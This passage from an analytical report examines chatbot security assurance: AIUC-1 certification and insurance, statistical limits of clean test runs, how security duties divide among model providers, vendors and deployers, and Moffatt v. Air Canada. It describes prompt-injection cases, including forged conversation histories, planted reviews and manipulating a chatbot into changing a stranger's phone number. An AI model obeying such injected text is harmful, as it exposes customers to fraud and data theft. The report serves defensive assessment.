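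According to Sigman, AIUC also helps applicants close the gaps it finds. International rules forbid ISO certification bodies from consulting on the management systems they certify. Schellman says it works "as an independent assessor only", but that statement covers its own audit, not AIUC's testing. Vendors also choose and pay their auditors, as they do for SOC 2, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business.

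AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would suffer if certified agents caused losses. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument about developers of the most advanced AI. It proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers would risk their own capital on their safety assessments.

How well the argument applies to AIUC depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, press reports indicate that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for insurers such as Beazley, which pay the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on the size of the losses. Bad certificates could therefore cost AIUC income, but the insurers would bear most of the loss.

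The insurers have a stronger reason to want honest tests. But an insurer can also protect itself by setting a low coverage limit or excluding the most likely losses. Certified agents could then fail fairly often without costing it much, and the insurance would do little to keep the tests honest. The founders' argument therefore depends on the terms of the policies.

In the filing, AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If many vendors passed the same simulations, they could all miss the same flaw, which would add to the systemic risk from sharing models and suppliers.

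AIUC-1 has also gained some outside support. Zeltser had noted that its status as a standard rested on AIUC's own authority, whereas the AICPA governs SOC 2 and accredited bodies certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that in October 2026 the AICPA became AIUC's partner in a new assurance certification. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

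Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for chatbots because SOC 2 covers the vendor's stored credentials and AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour. The accountants' backing may also make the certificate more widely accepted. AIUC's conflict of interest would remain unless someone else ran the tests and issued the certificates, or AIUC gave up its insurance income.

### What the ElevenLabs policy covers

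In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy tied to AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers financial losses from an agent's false statements and from leaked data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy applies to the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

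ElevenLabs gives the example of an agent giving a customer incorrect information. Air Canada's chatbot, which was not on ElevenLabs' platform, caused a loss of that kind. The announcement does not name the insurer or state a limit, deductible or exclusions. It also leaves unclear whether a deployer can claim under ElevenLabs' policy or has to get certified and buy its own.

The policy's usefulness to a bank could depend on these details. If a thief persuades the bank's voice agent to change a customer's phone number and then empties her account, the agent has said nothing false and may have leaked no data. AIUC's chief executive names unauthorised actions among the risks that the certification addresses, but the policy does not necessarily cover every risk that the tests cover.

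Armilla, a rival insurer, sells a separate AI policy with limits of up to $25 million. It covers other people's financial losses from AI errors, claims over defamation or disclosed secrets, mistakes by AI agents, and some regulatory costs. It also covers "non-breach" privacy claims, in which the model's replies disclose private information without a break-in. The term "non-breach" suggests that stolen tokens, as in the Drift breach, would fall under ordinary cyber insurance.

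Deployers may therefore need several policies, particularly since some general insurers have begun to exclude AI losses. In a report covered in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, AIUC expects disputes over which policy should pay when an agent causes harm. The deployer might blame the developer, who might reply that the deployer gave the agent too much access. Before buying cover, a bank could ask each insurer to confirm in writing whether it would pay if a caller persuaded the bank's voice agent to change someone else's phone number.

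## Why can a certified chatbot still fail?

Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, already had most of the assurance a buyer would normally ask for before thieves used its tokens to enter its customers' accounts in August 2025. In July, Salesloft's *Security & Compliance* page listed a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 examination covering Drift, yearly ISO/IEC 27001 audits, a bug bounty, automated scans of its source code and at least one outside security assessment a year. By then, an intruder had spent months in the account where Salesloft kept that code.

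The auditors did not necessarily make a mistake. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the latest one mentioned a weakness in how Salesloft stored credentials. Salesloft told customers that it followed a principle of "least access required", but this referred to its own staff's access to its servers, not to the tokens that customers had granted Drift. Some of those tokens could read years of support tickets.

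### Testing the model but not the application

A model can do well in tests and still fail inside a badly built application. When Kaya and colleagues tried to make a shop's chatbot send staff a malicious link, the version running Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 30 attempts that used ordinary chat messages. When the software let the attacker forge an earlier reply from the chatbot, all 30 attempts worked. A safety report could accurately describe the model as resistant to attacks typed into the chat, but anyone who deployed it with a vulnerable plugin would still be exposed.

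Similarly, someone who graded only the assistant's replies during Meta's password resets would probably have agreed with Meta that the assistant worked as intended, because it politely did what users asked.

### Changes after the test

A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in a few minutes, and a vendor can switch to another model without the deployer noticing. New tools can change a chatbot even more. The most popular plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study added tools in February 2025, so a test in January would have examined chatbots that could only produce text.

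Retrieval can change a chatbot even if nobody changes its settings. Many plugins regularly recopy the deployer's website to keep the chatbot up to date, so a malicious review posted the day after a test can end up in the model's input.

Testing more often helps, but it leaves gaps. The known misuse of Meta's assistant ran from April 17 to May 31. If a software update had introduced the fault in early April, quarterly tests on April 1 and July 1 would have missed the whole episode. But the fault may have been older. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. If so, the April test might have found it.

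### Settings that the vendor's certificate leaves out

ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million voice agents. No assessor could examine them all, so deployers have to certify their own. The platform gives them a head start of up to 75% on certification, but that figure does not measure the remaining risk. The part left to the deployer may include the tool that changes a customer's phone number, which could matter more than everything the platform has covered.

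Deployers often make few changes to the vendor's settings. Of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted from live chatbots, 76% were minor variations on standard templates. A vendor that tests its templates thoroughly can therefore protect many deployers, but a weak template exposes every deployer that uses it. These tests also won't cover the custom tools that some deployers add.

Everyone can overlook the permissions on a token. Harika (2025), in *The Salesloft Drift OAuth Supply-Chain Attack*, calls the access organisations grant to outside software a blind spot across all industries. The vendor's auditor has little reason to ask what each customer's token permits, and the customer's auditor may not think of the chat window as a way into the sales records. A certificate that describes its scope only as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses, according to *What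 to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

### What 5,000 clean tests prove

A bank's chatbot that passes all 5,000 of its tests may still fail sometimes. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. Likewise, a medical complication may still be possible even if no patient in a trial has suffered it yet.

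If the chatbot fails each independent test with probability *p*, its chance of passing all 5,000 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0006, or 0.06%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.06% the 95% upper limit. They have a shortcut called the rule of three, which is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests. (The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05.)

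A failure rate of 0.06% would still mean 600 failures in a million similar attempts. The true rate could be much lower, but 5,000 tests are too few to show that. A chatbot that failed 0.03% of the time would have about a 22% chance of passing all 5,000, and would then fail about 300 times in a million attempts. The bank would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

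Real certification tests usually support a weaker conclusion. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests covered 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 tests each. Even if the agents had passed every test, the upper limit for an average category would be about 0.7%. The tests may also not be independent. If 5,000 tests consist of 100 attacks in 50 translations each, and the translations always give the same result as the original, the bank has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

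The final results can also look better than they should. Companies fix the weaknesses that testing reveals before they receive the certificate, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, the maker of the certified support agent. That is good practice, but if the assessor then repeats the same tests, a clean result mostly shows that the fixes worked. New attacks would be more useful for finding flaws that nobody has found yet.

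Many tests on one component can hide how little another has been tested. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 2020 result about systems made of several parts. Engineers first list every smallest combination of parts that could bring the system down by failing together, then find the combination with the fewest tests in total. If all those tests were clean, 3 divided by their number gives a cautious 95% upper limit on the whole system's failure rate. At Meta, a faulty address check was enough on its own, so 5,000 clean tests on the model and ten on the address check would have given a limit of about 30%.

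### Attackers don't choose their messages at random

Even the 0.06% limit holds only if future conversations resemble the tests. Suppose the bank's chatbot skips its identity check whenever a customer mentions a particular branch manager, and one honest customer in 10,000 does so. There is a 61% chance that 5,000 randomly chosen conversations will never mention her. A fraudster who discovers the flaw will mention her every time and always bypass the check.

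Attackers can also keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows that a clean test record limits the risk from repeated attacks only if one also makes an assumption about what the attacker loses by failing. If each attempt had an independent 0.06% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 45% chance in 1,000. A bank that blocks an account after three failures can therefore rely on its test results more than one that lets anyone start a new chat after failing.

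Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date because attackers rewrite the ones that fail. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the comparison described earlier, gives two reasons why defences that stopped nearly all the fixed attacks still failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. Many defences check whether a passage looks suspicious instead of whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. Training on simulated attacks also doesn't prepare a model for strategies missing from the simulations.

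*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study that broke 12 published defences, found that their developers had not used a common test procedure. One vendor's "99% blocked" and another's "95% blocked" may therefore refer to different attacks.

Adaptive tests can mislead too. *RAISED* (2026) tested a newly trained model with a program that improves its injections by learning from earlier attempts. Every early attempt failed, so the program had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A buyer could ask a testing company to run its attacks on an undefended copy of the chatbot as well. If they fail there too, the clean result is little evidence that the defence works.

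### Would the usual assessments have found the faults?

The table below considers the Instagram password resets, the theft of Drift's tokens, and the plugins that accepted forged conversations and copied customer reviews. Every verdict is a judgement about what a competent assessment would probably have found, because nobody has carried out these assessments on the systems as they were at the time. Some of the faults predate EN 304 223 and AIUC-1, so the verdicts for those standards assume that they already existed.

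| Form of assurance | Instagram | Salesloft Drift | Website plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety report | No. The missing check was outside the model. | No. The thieves did not use the model. | No. A provider would normally test its model with genuine conversation histories. |
| Penetration test | Probably, if it covered the assistant's own recovery route. One trial account would have been enough. | Perhaps, if it covered the code account and the cloud servers. A test of the chat window would have missed the problem. | Probably for forged histories, since testers routinely alter what a browser sends. Less likely for reviews. |
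| Red teaming through the chat | Probably, if someone asked for a link to the wrong address. Attempts to make the model break its rules would have missed the fault. | No. No chat message would have revealed the intruder. | Partly. Typed attacks would have missed forged histories, but a planted review would have exposed the other flaw. |
| Bug bounty | Perhaps. The fault was easy to find, but a stolen username could be worth more than a reward. | Perhaps. Salesloft had a bounty, but its rules may not have let researchers probe the code account. | Yes, but late. A report led the most popular plugin to fix forged histories. |
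| SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 | Probably not. Auditors review access controls but seldom try a customer's password reset. | Perhaps. Stored credentials are within their scope, but Salesloft had both and the theft still happened. | Probably not. Neither normally involves checking whether a conversation is genuine. |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Perhaps. A good risk assessment would have considered thieves, but the audit would not have tested the address check. | Probably not. It concentrates on how a company manages AI. | Probably not. A well-managed vendor could still have made this programming mistake. |
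| EN 304 223 | Perhaps. It requires tests before release, but the company could have left out this one. | Perhaps. It requires companies to protect a system's components, but not to hire an independent assessor. | Perhaps. The required tests might have included altered messages. |
| AIUC-1 | Perhaps. Its testers look for unauthorised actions, but they would have had to try a wrong address. | Probably not. Its technical tests concentrate on the agent, although the July 2026 release added leaked credentials. | Partly. Planted text is an obvious test, but forged histories require testers to alter browser traffic. |

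Drift is the hardest case because Salesloft already had several of these forms of assurance, and they did not prevent the theft. At Meta and the plugin vendors, a simple test of the right part of the system would probably have been enough.

User feedback would not have helped much at Meta. At launch, Meta reported that most people who had given feedback on the assistant described a positive experience, but a thief who received someone else's reset link would also have been satisfied.

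### How many organisations test?

No official survey appears to count how many deployers test their customer-facing chatbots. The closest evidence is Britain's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. The survey covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Its section on AI was new, so there are no comparable results from the 2025 edition.

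About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes for managing its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The share with practices or processes could be higher among businesses that had adopted AI, since the group includes some that were only considering it. But 21% of all businesses had adopted AI, so even if every business with these practices or processes was among them, only about 35% of adopters would have any. A "practice" may also be just a rule about what staff can paste into a chatbot.

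Ordinary security testing is uncommon too. In the previous 12 months, 13% of businesses had done a penetration test, 18% had done a vulnerability audit, and 32% had used security monitoring tools. Much of the work in some audits concerns management. Of the businesses that had an audit, 77% said it checked whether they had a cyber security strategy. Overall, 52% of businesses took at least one step to identify cyber risks, which was not a statistically significant change from 49% in the 2025 survey.

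Only 15% of businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. The share was 12% among the smallest businesses and 48% among large ones. When buying software, 38% said security was not a major concern because they bought from established companies, but Salesloft was also an established company. One medium-sized firm told interviewers that it had bought a customer records system without multi-factor authentication, even though its own security contact had pointed out the problem.

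The share of large businesses that required suppliers to hold some kind of certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year. This puts more pressure on chatbot vendors to get certified, but it does not require anyone to test the deployer's own tools and settings.

Small deployers are the least likely to hire someone to attack their own chatbot as a test. Kaya and colleagues found broken chatbots on many of the websites they visited, and an owner who has not noticed that a chatbot is broken has probably not paid anyone to test it this way.

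### What holds back independent testing

A deployer that wants an independent assessment may have trouble getting a good one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent assessors are a relatively small part of it. The government identifies four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

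Buyers can't easily judge the quality of an assessor. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but in September 2025 no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued one. Some of the assessors' tools are also doubtful. A report cited by the government suggests that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm.

Skilled assessors are also scarce. The work may require knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and the relevant industry, and there is no clear route into the profession, so assurance companies train many of their own auditors.

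Getting information may be the biggest obstacle to assessing chatbots, because several companies hold the evidence. An assessor may need to see the system's inputs and outputs, its limits, and how the company monitors and updates it. The government found that companies sometimes refuse to share this information because they want to protect trade secrets, have other priorities or don't realise how risky their systems are. Some companies have never recorded it properly. Even if a bank cooperates fully, its assessor could face all of these problems with the chatbot vendor.

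The government says assessors know too little about how developers build new systems, and investors have little incentive to pay for better testing methods. It has promised an £11 million fund to support new testing methods.

The government decided to start by building a profession of qualified assessors. It considered certifying their methods as well, but judged the market too immature. Certifying a method takes time and money, which would be hardest on small firms, and a certificate could suggest that experts agree on the right tests when they do not. The roadmap does not cover the certification of AI products, so it does not endorse any chatbot certificate.

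Some of this work is under way. UKAS is developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. In June 2026, the technology trade association techUK, whose members would benefit from a larger market, reported that insurers were taking assurance into account in coverage decisions (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*).

### Is partial assurance worth having?

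Incomplete testing can still prevent a lot of harm. When a test finds a flaw in a shared vendor's product, one fix can protect many customers, just as one breach can harm many. Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the vendor of the most popular plugin through its bug bounty, and the vendor fixed it for everyone. About 4,000 websites used the plugin in August 2024, and about 7,600 did by April 2025. Their owners did not have to pay for the research or even know about it.

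Certification can bring similar benefits. A company that fixes its chatbot to pass a test ends up with a safer chatbot, even if the passing result proves little. Some British businesses reported this kind of benefit from Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security certificate. One medium-sized firm told survey interviewers that the process had helped it find gaps it might have missed, but a charity saw the certificate mainly as a way to get cheaper insurance.

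It is harder to say how much risk these efforts remove. In the British survey, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 42% of the smallest, although large businesses do far more testing. Large businesses are more attractive targets and probably notice more attacks, so these figures don't show that testing is useless. It would be better to compare losses from certified and uncertified chatbots with similar powers, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Insurers may be the first to have the necessary claims data.

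The benefit also depends on how the buyer uses the certificate. A bank that skips its own tests because of it could end up less safe than one that trusted nobody. If the bank instead accepts the vendor's evidence on common attacks, it can spend its testing budget on its own tools and tokens. To test the tool that changes phone numbers, for example, it could create two trial accounts, log in to one and try to change the other's number.

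## How is the security work divided between model provider, platform vendor and deployer?

A bank can test its own phone-number tool, but if the test fails it can't retrain the model or rewrite the vendor's software. The bank, the platform vendor and the model provider have to split the work, often without writing the split down. Cloud companies had the same problem and answered it with "shared responsibility" charts, which list what the cloud company secures and what the customer must secure. Industry groups have now drawn up similar charts for AI.

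### A catalogue of controls sorted by role

The most detailed division of the security work comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), launched in July, lists 243 controls in 18 subject areas. Each control is a short statement of something an organisation should do. The matrix is free and voluntary, and comes with a questionnaire that companies can use to assess themselves or a supplier.

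The alliance defines five roles. Its "model provider" has the usual meaning. A platform vendor is normally an "application provider", which builds finished applications on somebody else's model, though a vendor that sells tools for building agents may count as an "orchestrated service provider". The deployer is an "AI customer", and the fifth role is the cloud company that supplies the computers. A bank that writes its own chatbot is both an application provider and an AI customer, and has the duties of both. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) explains that the roles matter because responsibility for an AI system is often spread across all of these layers.

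In June 2026 the alliance published separate guidelines for each role. The table follows three kinds of work through them.

| Work | Model provider | Platform vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model against attackers | Study attackers' methods and test the model, with and without access to its internals | Rank the weaknesses, fix the worst first and report at least yearly | "Not Applicable" |
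| Making the model more resistant | Train it on examples of attacks and retest it | "Not Applicable" | "Not Applicable" |
| Penetration tests by outsiders | At set intervals and after major changes | The same | The same |
| Access control | Limit who can change models and training data | Give customers detailed permissions and ways to restrict each tool | Set those permissions and review them for least privilege |
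| Logging | Offer logging that customers can configure | Record what goes into the model and what comes out | Review the logs for misuse |

Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) sensibly excuses deployers from making the model more resistant because they don't train it and have no access to it. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) excuses vendors because they lack the model's weights, the numbers set during training. That reason doesn't apply to a vendor that runs an open-weight model, since it has the weights. However, in a separate control on open models, the alliance tells vendors to attack the model themselves and lists retraining among the possible fixes.

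The alliance tells every party to commission penetration tests, but not in the chapter on model security. A compliance officer who read only that chapter might see "Not Applicable" beside model testing and conclude that the bank never has to attack its own chatbot. The alliance also tells customers to focus their threat planning on insider misuse and "business logic abuse", which means exploiting a service's own rules to get something one isn't owed, for example by making a false refund claim.

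The vendor's and deployer's duties complement each other better on access control. The vendor has to build separate permissions for, say, reading a record and changing it, and the deployer has to choose among them. A deployer can't grant a narrower permission than the vendor's software supports. For agents, the alliance also tells vendors to let deployers restrict a tool according to who is making the request. A deployer could then let a chatbot change the logged-in customer's phone number but no one else's.

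The matrix also covers the check that failed at Meta. Its guidance on credentials, addressed to every party, calls for identity verification before a password reset. That is more explicit than anything in AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents. Still, an assessor could assume the guidance covers only employees' passwords and never test the customer chatbot.

Every party should log the full content of what it receives and produces. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) makes the model provider specifically responsible for offering logging options that customers can connect to their own systems. Most of the plugin vendors that Kaya and colleagues studied would have fallen short of the spirit of this guidance because their dashboards left out the retrieved text, although a vendor that kept a complete log and showed customers none of it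 could argue that it had complied.

In much of the guidance, many controls assign the same duties to "all actors", so the model provider, platform vendor and deployer cannot show which duties belong to another. Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* promises "clear responsibility mapping", but its list of providers that share responsibility leaves out the customer.

### Can one party answer for each part?

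To avoid disputes over responsibility, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for "exactly one accountable party per component" in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). According to the framework, after an incident the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model's limitations, while nobody contains the damage.

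CoSAI's main example is a customer-facing chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. It divides the accountability in four:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud or AI platform company answers for keeping customers' systems separate, so that the damage can't spread.
- The application developer, usually the platform vendor, answers for input checks and for the data controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
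- The deployer answers for classifying its data, deciding which of it the chatbot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

This list is useful to an investigator because several of these failures can occur at once. Responsibility is therefore less clearly divided than the rule suggests. If a token opened every customer's record, the vendor failed to control access and the deployer failed to define it. CoSAI's own chart for different kinds of service marks the customer's part in several layers as "shared".

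The framework also divides accountability for the text that the model receives. When the deployer buys a finished chatbot, the application developer is accountable for the system prompt and the retrieved documents. When the deployer builds on a vendor's platform, the deployer is accountable for the system prompt and shares accountability for the documents. Accountability for the same harm from a malicious review on a shop's website would therefore fall mainly on the vendor in the first case and be shared in the second.

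In both cases the customer organisation is responsible for user input. For a bank, this makes sense only if it means controlling who has to log in and what a message can trigger, because the bank can hardly control what strangers type into its chat window.

CoSAI's scale of autonomy, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, poses a harder problem for public chatbots. At the lowest levels a person starts every action, so the user or the user's organisation stays accountable. As the agent acts more independently, accountability moves to the companies that built it. The scale works when an employee asks an assistant to draft a letter, but when a thief asks a bank's chatbot to change a stranger's phone number, the "human in control" is the attacker. A deployer could classify such a chatbot as low-autonomy and, under CoSAI's evidence rules, need only the minimum documentation.

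### The US government's version

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, written with an advisory board that included the heads of leading AI companies. The framework divides voluntary duties among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

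The government's framework is much less specific than the matrix. Under it, operators should use strong security practices and be open with the public about their use of AI, but it doesn't specify which chatbot permissions they should review. It also has no separate role for a company that builds a product on another company's model, although many of the plugin flaws arose in such products. It puts more emphasis than the commercial charts on operators monitoring how AI performs in use and sharing the results with developers, so that a model provider can learn from incidents such as a fraud at the bank.

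The framework lost its sponsors in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board's creation and the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees. The framework was voluntary, so there were no rules to repeal. More recent US advice has come from CISA, part of the same department, and its foreign partners. It includes the guidance on AI agents described earlier, which is organised mainly by type of risk.

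### What model providers ask and what they promise

Model providers also divide the work through their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including finance, insurance, medicine, critical infrastructure and essential government services. They also prohibit tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

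Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires businesses to tell people when they are talking to an AI. It also requires a qualified professional to review consumer-facing content or decisions in high-risk fields, such as health care and finance, before they are final. Under these rules, a bank's chatbot could explain fees but not approve loans by itself. The model provider and platform vendor cannot easily see whether the review takes place, because the provider sees the model's input and output, while a bank employee's approval happens elsewhere.

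The providers' promises to customers are narrower. Both companies publish results of injection tests, but their standard business terms do not guarantee that a model will resist an attack. Instead, they explain in their developer documentation how customers can reduce the danger. OpenAI, for example, warns developers who build agents not to put untrusted text into the high-priority messages reserved for the developer. Seven of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied made essentially that mistake with text copied from websites. The advice is sound, but a shop owner who installs a plugin has no reason to read documentation written for programmers.

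Providers promise more about model changes. In late 2025, OpenAI let developers pin their software to a dated version of a model to keep its behaviour consistent. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Google offered a "latest" label that switched automatically to newer Gemini models, with two weeks' notice by email. Providers often revise the pages that set out these terms, so deployers need to check the current wording.

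The provider sends notice of a change to the account holder. If that is the platform vendor, the bank learns of the change only if the vendor passes the notice on.

### Who is best placed to prevent the harm?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. This idea from accident law is also a good way to divide security work, provided that party can see the problem. The table applies it to faults described earlier.

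| Fault | Who could see it | Who could fix it | Cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The browser can forge the conversation | The vendor, or a tester who alters browser traffic | The vendor | One software change, plus complaints from customers who relied on editing messages |
| Strangers' reviews reach the model as trusted text | The vendor; the deployer only if it can see the model's full input | The vendor, by separating the text; the deployer, by excluding those pages | Moderate, with some loss of useful answers |
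| A token opens too many records | The vendor and the deployer | Either: the vendor can request less, or the deployer can grant less | Low if the software supports narrow permissions |
| Nothing checks identity before an account change | The deployer | The deployer | A simple check, plus another route for customers who have lost their old phone or email |
| The model believes a plausible lie | The provider in tests; the deployer in its logs, usually afterwards | The provider can make it rarer; the deployer can take the decision away from the model | Training is expensive, but every customer shares the benefit |

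The argument for making the deployer do the security work is that the deployer grants the chatbot its permissions. A bank's chatbot can't change a customer's phone number unless the bank lets it, and only the bank knows its own procedures and controls the system that makes the change. The NCSC and Simon Willison advise limiting a chatbot's powers, which also supports this argument.

This argument is convincing for the third and fourth faults but weak for the others. About 4,000 websites used the most popular plugin in August 2024. If a basic security test cost $1,000, testing every site would cost $4 million and find the same flaw 4,000 times. Few small businesses would pay for the test, and owners who did could remove the chatbot or complain to the vendor but couldn't fix the flaw.

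Others would make the model provider responsible for security, because only the provider can change a closed model. One improvement reaches every chatbot that uses the new version, including those whose owners don't know about prompt injection. The recent fall in attack success rates shows that providers can achieve a great deal this way. A provider also handles traffic from many deployers, so it could detect the same attack against hundreds of them, if its privacy commitments allowed it to inspect that traffic.

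But training would not have protected the Instagram accounts, and it can't enable a model to determine whether a customer's story about a branch employee is true. The provider doesn't know who is logged in or what the token permits. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini, concluded that developers should not rely on training alone. A provider has a commercial interest in handing work to its customers, but evidence from other researchers supports this conclusion.

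The platform vendor is best placed to do the security work where deployers are small. Most small deployers barely change the standard system prompt, so the vendor's defaults are effectively the security policy of thousands of businesses. One fix by the vendor of the most popular plugin protected every website that used it, and no other party could have protected so many sites with so little effort.

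A vendor may be able to fix a flaw but have little reason to, because customers who can't see the flaw won't leave over it. Most of the other plugin vendors had not fixed the same flaw when the study came out. More central control also makes the vendor a more attractive target, as the Drift breach showed, so a vendor that takes on more of the security work should hold fewer access tokens, each with narrower permissions.

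The division of work therefore depends on the deployer. A shop that installs a plugin and changes its greeting can reasonably expect safe defaults, and the vendor should do most of the security work. A bank that adds a tool for changing phone numbers creates a risk its vendor may not know about, and it has the staff to test that tool. Neither can delegate the final check on an account change, because only the organisation that keeps the account knows whose it is.

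### Work that falls between the companies

Even a sensible division of security work leaves gaps where one company depends on another. CoSAI says its framework leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts. The alliance leaves much of the detail to service agreements.

Incident notification is the most urgent example. The alliance tells every party to report serious breaches, including those at suppliers, but sets no deadline of its own. It also advises deployers to agree on the technical facts and the message with their suppliers before telling customers. That prevents confusion but could delay an urgent warning. After the Drift breach, people who had pasted passwords into Cloudflare's support tickets needed to know that those passwords had been stolen, even if nobody yet knew how the intruder got in.

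Manipulating a chatbot may not count as a breach. Suppose a fraudster persuades one shop's chatbot to issue a $400 refund. The shop tightens its rules, but the vendor's other customers remain exposed to the same message. The alliance asks companies to notify others that depend on them when a vulnerability or a fix affects their systems. This covers a vendor warning its customers, but the vendor first has to hear about the problem from the shop. CoSAI's list of the minimum evidence to request from suppliers includes test results, audit reports and incident response commitments, but no procedure for passing on a new attack.

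Another gap appears when the model changes. Under the matrix, the model provider keeps a dated log of changes, and the vendor checks that its documentation still matches the model. The deployer should commission a new penetration test after a major change, but the alliance excuses it from monitoring the model's performance for sudden shifts, so it may not know that anything has changed. If the vendor switches models, the deployer could still be relying on a test of the chatbot with the old model.

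Responsibility for logs is the hardest to settle after an incident. The alliance tells each company to keep its incident records in a separate store and to define in contracts who owns them. It also tells vendors to remove personal data and credentials from logs, which protects customers if someone steals the logs. But an investigator may need those details to learn whose phone number the chatbot changed, and to what. One solution, which the alliance allows, is to replace each number with a code and keep the key elsewhere under tight control.

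A model provider's records may also be deleted before the deployer discovers misuse. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the text of requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Meta took 44 days to discover the misuse of its support assistant. A deployer that took as long and had kept no copy of its own would find the earliest conversations already deleted.

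## Who is legally answerable when a chatbot causes harm?

Voluntary frameworks can describe the security work a company should do, but only laws and contracts can make the company pay when that work fails. Courts have started to decide who is legally responsible for a chatbot's false statements, though they have decided very little about manipulated chatbots or leaked records.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

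Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund, though it admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

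In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A company commits this wrong when it carelessly gives a customer false information and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase often attributed to the airline itself, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

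He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

The ruling is a weak guide to more complicated cases. A small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the analysis rather superficial. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, as the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution*. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them. A company that had presented this evidence might have had a defence.

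Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and no vendor or model provider was a party to the case. The legal test also fits security breaches poorly, because it requires a victim who relied on what the chatbot told them, and a bank customer whose records leak to a stranger may never have used the chatbot.

### Two German rulings

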